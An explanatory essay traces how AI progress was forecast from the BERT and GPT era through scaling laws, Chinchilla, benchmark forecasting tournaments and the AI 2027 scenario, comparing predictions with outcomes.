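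Nadella replied to Scott's email the same day, copying in the chief financial officer. He called it a very good email that explained "why I want us to do this". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 (Confino, 2024, *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*). Nadella's reply suggests that he already favoured the deal, so the email may have strengthened the case for it rather than prompted it. Scott was also arguing for spending, which gave him a reason to make the gap look wide.

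The public learned of this only five years later. According to OODA Loop's *Microsoft Concern Over Google's Lead Drove OpenAI Investment* (2024), the email was released at the end of April 2024, and large parts of it remain blacked out. In 2019, outsiders could see the investment but not the six months of trouble with BERT that helped to justify it.

Lehman and Scott drew opposite lessons from BERT. Lehman feared that it would make Google's user data less valuable and so help Google's rivals. Scott found that a rival needed computing infrastructure on Google's scale, which was harder to get than the training text. Both could be right, since BERT reduced the need for user data but increased the need for computing power.

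### A tool, a new paradigm or a step towards general AI?

Nobody in these groups denied that the models were useful. They disagreed more about whether the change was a new paradigm, partly because they used the word in different senses. In his July 2018 essay in The Gradient, Ruder called the move from pretraining one layer to pretraining the entire model "one key paradigm shift". That was accurate for people who built language systems, because the move changed the first step of almost every project. The researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed used "paradigm shift" for something that happens every few years. A shift of that kind can transform a speciality without giving outsiders much evidence about the future of AI.

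The deeper disagreement, about general AI, began in earnest with GPT-2. Marcus had judged the systems of 2018 by what they still could not do. Shah was more impressed by how many things GPT-2 could do after learning only to predict text. He acknowledged that it came nowhere near the best specialised systems on tasks such as summarising a document, but pointed out that nobody had trained it to summarise.

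## What did people in 2018 and 2019 expect next, and were they right?

Forecasters in 2018 and 2019 were mostly right that pretrained language models would soon spread through the field. They were less accurate about what would improve the models. Many language researchers expected progress to come from specialised training tasks, added knowledge and better theory, while OpenAI argued for more computing power and text. By 2020 the results supported OpenAI's view. Hardly anyone wrote that people would soon type instructions to one general model instead of fine-tuning a separate copy for each task.

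### Ruder's forecasts

Sebastian Ruder left the fullest record of what he expected. In his July 2018 essay in The Gradient, he made one forecast with a date and named two limits of language models. At the end of the year he made three predictions for 2019. Dar relayed these to data scientists in *A Technical Overview of AI & ML (NLP, Computer Vision, Reinforcement Learning)*.

| Date | Forecast or limit | Verdict |
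|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | "In a year's time" practitioners will download language models instead of word vectors | Right |
| July 2018 | "A single monolithic model is ill-equipped" for certain tasks | Wrong about the tasks he named |
| July 2018 | Most common sense is "difficult to learn from text alone" | True of the models of 2018, too pessimistic about larger ones |
| End of 2018 | Features from language models "will become ubiquitous" | Right |
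| End of 2018 | Specialised pretrained features will complement them | Researchers built some, but they did not become standard |
| End of 2018 | Deep models that work across languages will emerge | Right, though by another route |

The first forecast came true on time, at least among researchers. In January 2019, halfway through the year he had allowed, Ruder wrote in *Challenges in Few-shot learning; 2019 predictions; JAX; Explainable models; MT reading list* (2019) that models using ELMo, ULMFiT, BERT or something similar dominated the field's best results. In June he co-taught a conference tutorial, *Transfer Learning in Natural Language Processing*, whose abstract still predicted only that such methods would "likely become a common tool". After the field's main conference that summer, *Trends in Natural Language Processing* described fine-tuning an off-the-shelf pretrained model as the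 "de facto technique". Ruder's forecast was about practitioners, though, and some of them probably switched later.

The forecast about languages was also mostly right. Ruder expected the new models to build on word vectors that several languages share. His review *10 ML & NLP Research Highlights of 2019* described several models that worked across languages, but they had learned from plain text in many languages without any explicit link between them. They transferred surprisingly well even between languages with no vocabulary in common, and he wrote that nobody yet understood why.

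His expectation of specialised features was the least accurate. *10 Exciting Ideas of 2018 in NLP*, from December 2018, explained it and praised a method that pretrains on pairs of words and the contexts that join them. The method had helped with question answering and natural language inference, and he expected more pretraining tasks designed for particular uses. He also expected researchers to build more knowledge of grammar into the transformer, for example by training one of its attention components to link each word to the word it depends on.

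In the January newsletter, Ruder wrote that stronger language models would "play an important role in the future", but he expected the gains in 2019 to come from better ways of using the existing models and from features that complemented them. Researchers did some of this that year, for instance by connecting pretrained models to databases of facts or to small programs that do arithmetic. But RoBERTa, which produced some of the year's largest gains, was BERT with longer training and more text.

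Ruder had illustrated the limits of a single model with the example of following characters through a story, which requires working out whom each pronoun refers to. Sixteen months later a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 90% on the Winograd schemas, which test this skill. The limit on common sense lasted longer. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-3 still had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge. Yejin Choi, who studies common sense in machines, told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that GPT-2's common-sense knowledge had been "near zero" and GPT-3's "about two-thirds good". Later models came close to human scores on tests like HellaSwag, but by then developers were also training on human feedback and sometimes on images, so it is hard to say how much models would have improved by training on text alone.

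### What others expected

In December 2018 the data-science site KDnuggets asked experts what had mattered that year and what would come next. Of the eleven who replied, only four mentioned pretrained language models (*Machine Learning & AI Main Developments in 2018 and Key Trends*, 2018). Rachel Thomas, who founded fast.ai with Jeremy Howard, forecast "rapid advances in NLP" for 2019 and cited Ruder's essay. She was right, though she had reason to be hopeful because fast.ai had helped start the trend.

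Others thought the easy progress was over. Anima Anandkumar, a research director at Nvidia, wrote that the "low hanging fruits of deep learning have been mostly plucked", and expected the next advances to come from combining simulations with real data. Andriy Burkov of the research firm Gartner said that chatbots had "reached their limits quite quickly", which was a fair description of the chatbots available in 2018. Daniel Tunkelang, a consultant, hoped for more breakthroughs in language but cited SWAG as proof of how far machines lagged behind people. But BERT, which he praised in the same reply, had come within two points of the human score on SWAG two months earlier.

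Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University gave the most perceptive answer when he suggested that "the biggest development was that there were no developments". He called the results of ELMo and BERT fantastic, but pointed out that Dai and Le had pretrained and fine-tuned language models on a smaller scale in 2015. He offered a cynical conclusion, that 2018 had produced no big ideas, and a positive one, that the field had not yet exhausted its existing ideas and that better hardware "may have a second act to play" in getting more out of them. The positive conclusion is close to what happened over the next two years, but it was an aside. His forecast for 2019 was a "reckoning" in which companies would scrap many machine-learning projects because pattern matching was unreliable. Nobody counted such projects well enough to check this forecast.

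The investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth publish a yearly review with forecasts for the next twelve months. *State of AI Report 2018* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2018) explained transfer learning at length, but none of its eight forecasts mentioned language. It came out on 29 June, the same month as GPT and nine days before Ruder's essay. *State of AI Report 2019* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2019) described an ImageNet-like moment for language and forecast that new start-ups applying the research would together raise over $100 million within a year.

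The two men publish grades for their own forecasts. State of AI Report lists three of the eight forecasts from 2018 as hits and one as partly right, and four of the six from 2019 as hits and one as partly right. Some of the grades are generous. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* counts the start-up forecast as a hit because of money raised by Gong.io, Chorus.ai, Rasa, ASAPP and others, but those four companies all existed before BERT, so they were not a wave of new start-ups.

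Another 2018 forecast was that a major research institution would stop publishing key work "due to geopolitical concerns". Benaich and Hogarth judged it correct, partly because OpenAI withheld GPT-2. But OpenAI's stated reason was the risk of misuse, such as fake news and impersonation, not geopolitics.

In a newsletter from late 2018, Ruder collected three broader opinions. One came from Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had reviewed the growth in computing power and concluded that "near-term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility". He gave no date, so we can't score his prediction, but he was looking at the trend that mattered. Another came from Luis von Ahn, the founder of the language-learning company Duolingo, who thought that art and work requiring personal communication were safe from AI in the near future, though the same issue reported that Christie's had just sold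 a computer-generated picture for $432,500.

The third opinion came from Stephen Merity, a language-modelling researcher, in an article titled *The compute and data moats are dead*. A "moat" is an advantage that protects a company from competitors, and Merity denied that a shortage of computing power kept others out of AI. Ruder largely agreed. He noted that one method of designing networks automatically had originally needed at least 32,400 processor-hours and now needed less than 16. He made an exception for the "very cutting-edge", such as systems that play StarCraft or Dota 2. Merity and Ruder were right that the computing needed to repeat a known result falls very quickly. But language modelling soon became another exception, and having more computing power became a greater advantage in that field.

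### OpenAI's case for scaling

When OpenAI released GPT in June 2018, it expected significant gains from "the well-validated approach of more compute and data". Improvements in word prediction were "well correlated" with improvements on downstream tasks, so it reasoned that better prediction should also help with the tasks. It also saw plenty of room to improve prediction, because it had used only a single machine with eight graphics processors and a few thousand books.

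The steady rise in GPT's zero-shot scores during training supported this. Untrained networks tested with the same methods did no better than chance, so the ability had to come from predicting text. It was still weak, and on question answering GPT did worse than a simple program that looks for the stretch of text with the most matching words.

The steady improvement came from one model at different stages of training, so the argument did not show what a much larger model would do. Four months later, the BERT paper provided some of the missing evidence by comparing six model sizes, each of which did better than the one before. OpenAI also gave no figure or date for its forecast. It listed doubts, including that books and web text contain incomplete and sometimes false information about the world.

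OpenAI did publish how much computation it had used. The unit was the petaflop-day, which is the work done in a day by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ calculations in all. Each of the eight processors could perform 12 teraflops (12 × 10¹² calculations a second) at best, and OpenAI estimated that training kept them about a third busy:

8 processors × 30 days × 12 teraflops × 1/3 = 960 teraflop-days = 0.96 petaflop-days

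For GPT-3, released less than two years later, the figure was about 3,640 petaflop-days. One can check this from the size of the model and its training text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) it trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two calculations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when training works out how to adjust the parameters. That makes six in total:

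6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ calculations

Dividing by 8.64 × 10¹⁹ gives about 3,650 petaflop-days, very close to the published figure. GPT-3 therefore took about 3,800 times as much computation as GPT. The machine that trained GPT in a month would have needed more than 300 years to train GPT-3.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Petaflop-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | June 2018 | 0.1 billion | 0.96 |
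| BERT, larger version | October 2018 | 0.34 billion | 6.16 |
| T5, largest version | October 2019 | 11 billion | 382 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3,640 |

Even someone who took OpenAI's argument seriously would probably have guessed too low. Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2019 Report* (2019) said that the computation used in AI training had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. At that rate, computation would have grown about 110 times in the 23 months from GPT to GPT-3, to roughly 100 petaflop-days. GPT-3 actually used about 35 times that amount. The trend described the largest training runs of any kind, and GPT's had been small, so language models were also catching up with the game-playing systems that had used the most computation until then.

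Scaling was expensive, but OpenAI could afford to continue. In April 2020, *The Cost of Training NLP Models* estimated that one training run of Google's T5 cost well over $1.3 million at list prices, and that the whole project may have cost $10 million. At the same price per calculation, a single run of GPT-3 would have cost about $12 million. That was a large sum for a university, but Microsoft had just invested $1 billion in OpenAI.

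### The opposite assumption

Sam Bowman, who helped to build GLUE, told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that the "background assumption" among most of his colleagues after BERT was that transformers would not get much better "without new breakthroughs". He says he came to doubt this when he saw how much of the progress on benchmarks came from scale.

Bowman was looking back from six or seven years later, and few people seem to have stated the assumption so plainly at the time. Anandkumar's remark about low-hanging fruit comes closest. Researchers' hopes fit Bowman's account better than their public predictions do. In his January 2019 newsletter, Ruder wished for "algorithmic innovations, and theoretical insights" and hoped the year would not only be about "slightly improving numbers on a leaderboard". He would have had little reason to worry about slight improvements if he had expected a thousand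 times more computation to transform the models.

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, was the first serious test. It had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT, and was trained on about ten times as much text. In his March newsletter, *GPT-2, Sequence generation in arbitrary order*, Ruder was impressed by its zero-shot results and by the trick of adding "TL;DR" (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") after an article to get a summary. He thought its sample texts looked "extremely coherent—if you're not concentrating", and noted that OpenAI had picked the best ones. He also warned readers not to make too much of its language-modelling records, because the earlier record holders had trained only on the much smaller collection of text that came with each test.

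GPT-2's scores gave sceptics plenty of evidence. It answered only 4% of questions correctly on Natural Questions, a set of real Google search queries. On CoQA, which tests answering questions in a conversation about a passage, it had an F1 of 55, and by 2020 the best fine-tuned systems were more than 35 points ahead. A reader in early 2019 could have taken GPT-2's results as a sign of what a larger model might do or as proof that fine-tuning was necessary.

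Ruder also feared that OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model would set "a precedent that will slow progress". OpenAI did follow that precedent with GPT-3. It never released the model's parameters, and it charged outside researchers to use it. Progress did not visibly slow, although nobody can know how fast it would have been otherwise.

A month after GPT-2, the computer scientist Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He wrote that researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped for a while, until simpler methods overtook those programs as computing became cheaper. He called the lesson bitter because it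 devalues researchers' expertise.

Sutton did not write about BERT or GPT-2 and gave no dates, so his essay is more a rule for making forecasts than a forecast. Applied to language in 2019, the rule implied that RoBERTa and GPT-2 were more promising than models with built-in grammar, which turned out to be right. But Sutton did not say how much computation is enough, and "ultimately" can cover any number of years. Language researchers noticed the essay quickly, and Ruder mentioned it in the titles of two consecutive newsletter issues.

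### GPT-3

The clearest test of these expectations came in May 2020, when *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3. The paper described GPT-3's training as a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of GPT-2's, with a larger model, more varied text and longer training. Bigger language models had so far kept getting better at prediction, so Brown, Mann and colleagues reasoned that the ability to pick up a task from its description might grow with size too.

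Brown and colleagues therefore did no fine-tuning. To have GPT-3 translate, for example, a user writes several English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then one more English sentence. The most likely continuation is a French translation of that last sentence, so the model produces one by predicting what comes next, as it always does. The researchers called this in-context learning. They usually gave the model between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens it could process at once, and did not change its parameters.

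On CoQA, GPT-3 had an F1 of 81.5 with no examples and 85.0 with several, compared with 55 for GPT-2. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, it got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score beat the best fine-tuned systems that also answered without looking anything up. The team also trained seven smaller versions to see how size mattered. Across 42 benchmarks, accuracy without examples rose steadily with size and accuracy with examples rose faster, so larger models were also better at using the examples.

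GPT-3 did badly on other tests. It was hardly better than chance at judging whether one sentence follows from another in Adversarial NLI, or whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected that this was partly because GPT-3 reads only from left to right, the weakness BERT's designers had set out to fix. Some of the good scores may be slightly too high. The team found 132 Winograd schemas in the training text, though accuracy was only 2.6% lower on the questions that were certainly new to the model.

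The assumption Bowman remembers had already failed on the standard benchmarks by summer 2019, when RoBERTa improved greatly on BERT without a new breakthrough. GPT-3 made the failure much harder to overlook. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that he had sat down with GPT-3 to show his group it was a "party trick" but had to admit it was more than that.

Still, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits". They objected that the training counts every word equally, whether or not it matters, and that a useful assistant has to pursue a goal, not merely predict text. They suggested learning from human judgements, using reinforcement learning and adding images. This proved to be one of the better forecasts of the period. To make ChatGPT, OpenAI had people rank answers from a model in the GPT-3 family,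 then used reinforcement learning to favour the kind they preferred. GPT-4 could take images as input.

### What researchers believed in 2022

Two years after GPT-3, Julian Michael, Bowman and colleagues asked language researchers about scaling in a survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022). They ran it in May and June 2022 and analysed answers from 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues since 2019, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Americans were over-represented, at 58%, and 73% of the respondents worked at universities. Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement and then guessed what share of their colleagues would.

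One statement was that existing techniques would be enough to solve "any important real-world problem" in the field, given the computing power and data that could exist this century. Only 17% of respondents agreed, but on average they guessed that 47% would. This 30-point error was the largest in the survey.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important problem | 17% |
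| Explicit linguistic structure will be necessary for some important problems | 50% |
| Built-in assumptions designed by experts will be necessary for some | 51% |
| One of the five most-cited systems in 2030 will draw on recent linguistics or cognitive science | 61% |
| Recent large models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% |

The respondents made the opposite error on linguistic structure, expert design and the most-cited systems, underestimating agreement among their colleagues by 12 to 19 percentage points. They also expected their colleagues to say that the most influential advances of the next ten years would most likely come from more hardware and data, but the most common answer was better formulation of problems and tasks.

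Michael and colleagues concluded that the public discussion of large models did not represent the field's views. Bowman later said that the people in industry who worked on scaling had never been closely involved with academic language research, so the loudest enthusiasts may not have been among those surveyed. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses about the field's views had the largest average error, 20.9 points, compared with 18.5 for those who were slightly confident.

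The 83% who rejected the statement did not necessarily expect scaling to fail. The statement covers every important problem and the rest of the century, so a person could reject it and still expect larger models to do very well. A majority of respondents thought that recent large models were significant steps towards AGI. The belief in linguistic structure is harder to reconcile with the evidence of the time. Michael and colleagues were surprised that 61% made this forecast, which runs to 2030, because the most-cited systems of 2022 did not seem to meet the description themselves.

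Liam Dugan, then a new doctoral student, read the survey's statements about six months before ChatGPT came out. He told Quanta Magazine that he thought people who believed scaling would lead to general intelligence "sound like nutcases".

### What hardly anyone predicted

In 2018 researchers debated whether to fine-tune a pretrained model or use it as a fixed source of features. Within five years many people were instead describing the task in words, a method now called prompting, and the wording could matter a great deal. *Dive into Deep Learning* cites a 2022 report that adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer was enough to make large models reason through some problems with decent accuracy.

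There were early hints that language models could do tasks without fine-tuning. In June 2018, OpenAI added the word "very" to film reviews so that GPT would classify their sentiment, and in February 2019 it added "TL;DR" to articles so that GPT-2 would summarize them. Ruder mentioned GPT's zero-shot ability and the "TL;DR" trick in his newsletters, but he based none of his forecasts on them. This was reasonable in 2018, when fine-tuned models were far ahead and zero-shot GPT lost to a program that matched words.

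General chat assistants surprised people even more. In early 2019 MIT Technology Review's list of breakthrough technologies, chosen by Bill Gates, included "smooth-talking AI assistants" that could book a restaurant table or arrange a parcel delivery. The magazine expected them in one to two years. In *GPT-2, Sequence generation in arbitrary order*, Ruder called this reasonable "for narrow domains". Both assumed that assistants would first learn to converse about a few practical errands. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it could discuss almost any subject but could not book a table.

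Chris Callison-Burch, the professor who had been so shocked by GPT-3, said of ChatGPT in 2025, "I didn't predict it. I don't think anyone did." Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalled that many of the problems his colleagues were working on disappeared "in a day". The closest thing to a written forecast was a passage in the GPT-3 paper that mentioned virtual assistants and recommended learning from human judgements. OpenAI's researchers published the paper in May 2020, after seeing what GPT-3 could do.

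## How well has AI progress been forecast since then?

Forecasters now have two aids that hardly existed in 2018. Scaling laws relate a language model's loss to its size and to the amount of text and computing power used to train it, and several organisations collect dated forecasts and later publish how they turned out. Scaling laws have predicted loss well but abilities much less well. Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress, though some have overestimated it since 2025.

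### Scaling laws

The Baidu study of December 2017 had related loss mainly to the amount of text. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI also related it to model size and computing power in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers with between 768 parameters and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss depended far more on scale than on design. For example, a network with six wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and about as many parameters.

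For a model that makes the best use of its computing power C, measured in petaflop-days, they found

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89. For the 0.96 petaflop-days of GPT and the 3,640 of GPT-3, the formula gives

L(0.96) = (3.2 × 10⁸)^0.050 = 2.66

L(3,640) = (8.5 × 10⁴)^0.050 = 1.76

or perplexities of about 14 and 6 per token. The constants apply only to this kind of web text, so 2.66 is not GPT's real loss on books. But the shape of the curve held up. When OpenAI published GPT-3 four months later, it reported that losses had kept following a power law over roughly another hundredfold increase in computing power, with small deviations.

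Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the formula would have to fail at around 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, where it would predict a lower loss than their recommended amount of text could support. They described this point as "many orders of magnitude away", though they warned that their estimate of it could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Training GPT-3, which was published that May, took more than a third of that compute.

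Their advice on how to use more computing power was wrong. For a tenfold increase, they recommended a model about five times as large and only about twice as much text. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the DeepMind team's rule of thumb as 20 tokens per parameter. The table applies both rules to the computing power of GPT-3.

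| | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of 2020 | 300–500 billion | 150–180 billion | Less than 0.5 |
| GPT-3 as built | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Rule of 2022 | 51 billion | 1 trillion | 20 |

The top row is a range because the 2020 figures assume training in small batches, which needs less computation but takes longer than laboratories can usually wait.

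*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, sets out the formula behind the correction:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The other two terms are the loss added by having a limited model and limited text. Training takes about 6ND calculations, so with a fixed compute budget C, a laboratory can reduce one of these terms only by increasing the other. To minimize their sum, N should grow in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, that exponent is about one half, and the model and its training text should grow at about the same rate.

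Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule by building Chinchilla. It used the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and learned from four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher, where a forecaster who extrapolated computing power alone would have predicted no gain.

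*Chinchilla Scaling* cites a finding that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower when the text is better. Developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter anyway, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheap to run.

### From loss to ability

Kaplan and colleagues warned that smoothly falling loss could hide sudden changes in what models can do, just as an economy's steady growth doesn't reveal the inventions behind it. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported many such changes. They called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some arithmetic tasks, for example, scores stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the rise.

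A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Each token right | Whole answer right |
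|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a test gives credit only if every token of a long answer is correct, raising a model's per-token accuracy from 50% to 70% seems to achieve almost nothing, while raising it from 80% to 95% can look like a breakthrough. Schaeffer and colleagues found that performance curves of this kind became much smoother under a measure that gives partial credit.

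Their reply is useful to forecasters, who can look for hidden progress in the partial scores. The jump still matters, because someone who needs a correct sum has no use for nine correct digits out of ten. A forecaster also has to choose the right partial measure before the jump, when it is harder to identify than afterward.

Researchers still disagree about how often scores on downstream tasks follow a predictable curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined models from two earlier projects and, more often than not, found no predictable curve. Some scores rose and fell, some showed no trend and some jumped. Changing the pretraining text could change the curve, and lower perplexity did not always bring a higher score. The researchers limited this conclusion to current practice and said better estimation methods might overcome the problem.

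One such method predicts the score directly from computing power. Forecasters commonly predict the loss from computing power and then the score from the loss, and an error in either step spoils the result. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted a simple power law relating computing power to the score, then used smaller training runs to predict the scores of larger ones. It counted a method as successful if its average relative error stayed below 10%. The direct method remained accurate over a wide range of cut-offs between the small and large runs, while the two-step methods failed more easily.

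Another suggestion is to forecast from losses on individual tokens, because an average over all tokens can hide a large improvement on the few that matter for a task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts a model's scores from these losses and the model's earlier scores. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, 44% lower than the usual formula's.

These successes are less helpful to an outsider comparing models from different companies. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training on instructions or human preferences after pretraining can change scores substantially without increasing pretraining computation. The switch to fine-tuning in 2018 was a change of the same kind.

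### The forecasts for MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had helped to create several benchmarks, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four of them. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy, and gave probabilities for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The table shows their central forecasts for 30 June 2022.

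| Benchmark | What a system has to do | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve contest mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognise actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognise pictures altered to mislead it | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were above the ranges to which the forecasters had given 90% probability, while the result for altered pictures was lower than they had expected. Chinchilla set the MMLU record, so the correction to the scaling law had pushed that result above the forecast range. Google's Minerva set the MATH record on the day of the deadline, and the forecasts would have looked much better if the deadline had been one day earlier.

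The Hypermind forecasters had little reason to try hard, since the prizes averaged about $20 per person for each question. But Steinhardt had also paid an experienced group of forecasters about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, and the score reached in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast. In 2021, Steinhardt had been startled that the Hypermind forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, when the best score so far was 6.9%. He thought the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than they did, but none had recorded forecasts that could test this.

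Steinhardt recorded his own forecasts before the next deadline. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reported that the score on MATH had reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and that the MMLU score was at the 66th percentile. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about equally well, and Hypermind's MMLU forecast was again far too low. He ranked Metaculus and himself first and Hypermind last, but two questions are weak support for a ranking, especially since he was one of the forecasters being ranked.

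Steinhardt had also published his reasoning, so readers could check it as well as the totals. He had correctly expected most of the MMLU gain to come from larger models, but he had estimated the benefit of making a model larger without adding training text. He later called this an oversight, more than a year after Chinchilla had shown how much extra text could help.

One forecaster commented that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result months before the public. Some replied that insiders should bet because doing so would make the market more accurate, while others said insiders owed their employers secrecy. The best evidence available to outsiders may therefore be months old.

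### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a larger contest in 2022. It brought together 169 people, some of them specialists and some "superforecasters", generalists with strong records. They answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

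| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score it reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters had given these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. As in the 2016 survey, these misses are not independent, since language models produced all four results. Timing may explain part of the gap between the groups. When the forecasters first answered, around the time of Minerva's release, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that MATH scores would exceed 55% in 2024. Steinhardt suspected that more of the specialists had already heard about Minerva.

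The superforecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected direct air capture to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide as it did.

Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical forecaster did not beat a program that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly, and such programs are hard to beat on these. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the program that extended the trend.

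Accuracy on these questions was also almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-term risks. This group's results suggest that a good record of forecasting next year's benchmarks is a poor guide to whom to believe about the coming decades.

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to collect experts' predictions over time. Unlike in the surveys since 2016, researchers can question the same panel members repeatedly.

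### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress through the end of that year. The organisers found most of them through social media and an AI newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were much more optimistic about the speed of progress than the superforecasters of 2022.

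| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
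| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to rise by 16 points, but they rose by 9. Some reasoned that companies work hard to improve on this test and that scores rise fast in the middle of a benchmark's life. Both arguments were sound, and Epoch AI could not fully explain why the forecast was too high. On Cybench, some respondents assumed the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would hesitate to publish high hacking scores.

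The revenue forecast started from an outdated figure. The actual total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew by a factor of 4.8, so even tripling the correct figure would have given a forecast of about $19.2 billion, which was far too low. Respondents also greatly overestimated public concern about technology.

Respondents who expected machines to outdo people by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. As in the tournament, accuracy on short-term questions did not show which group was right about the long term.

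A better-known forecast predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. That was their most likely year, and their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found that the measurable quantities in the scenario had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they raised this to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but other ways of averaging the same predictions also gave a slower pace than predicted, from 58% to 84%.

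### The forecasts of late 2026

In 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using it.

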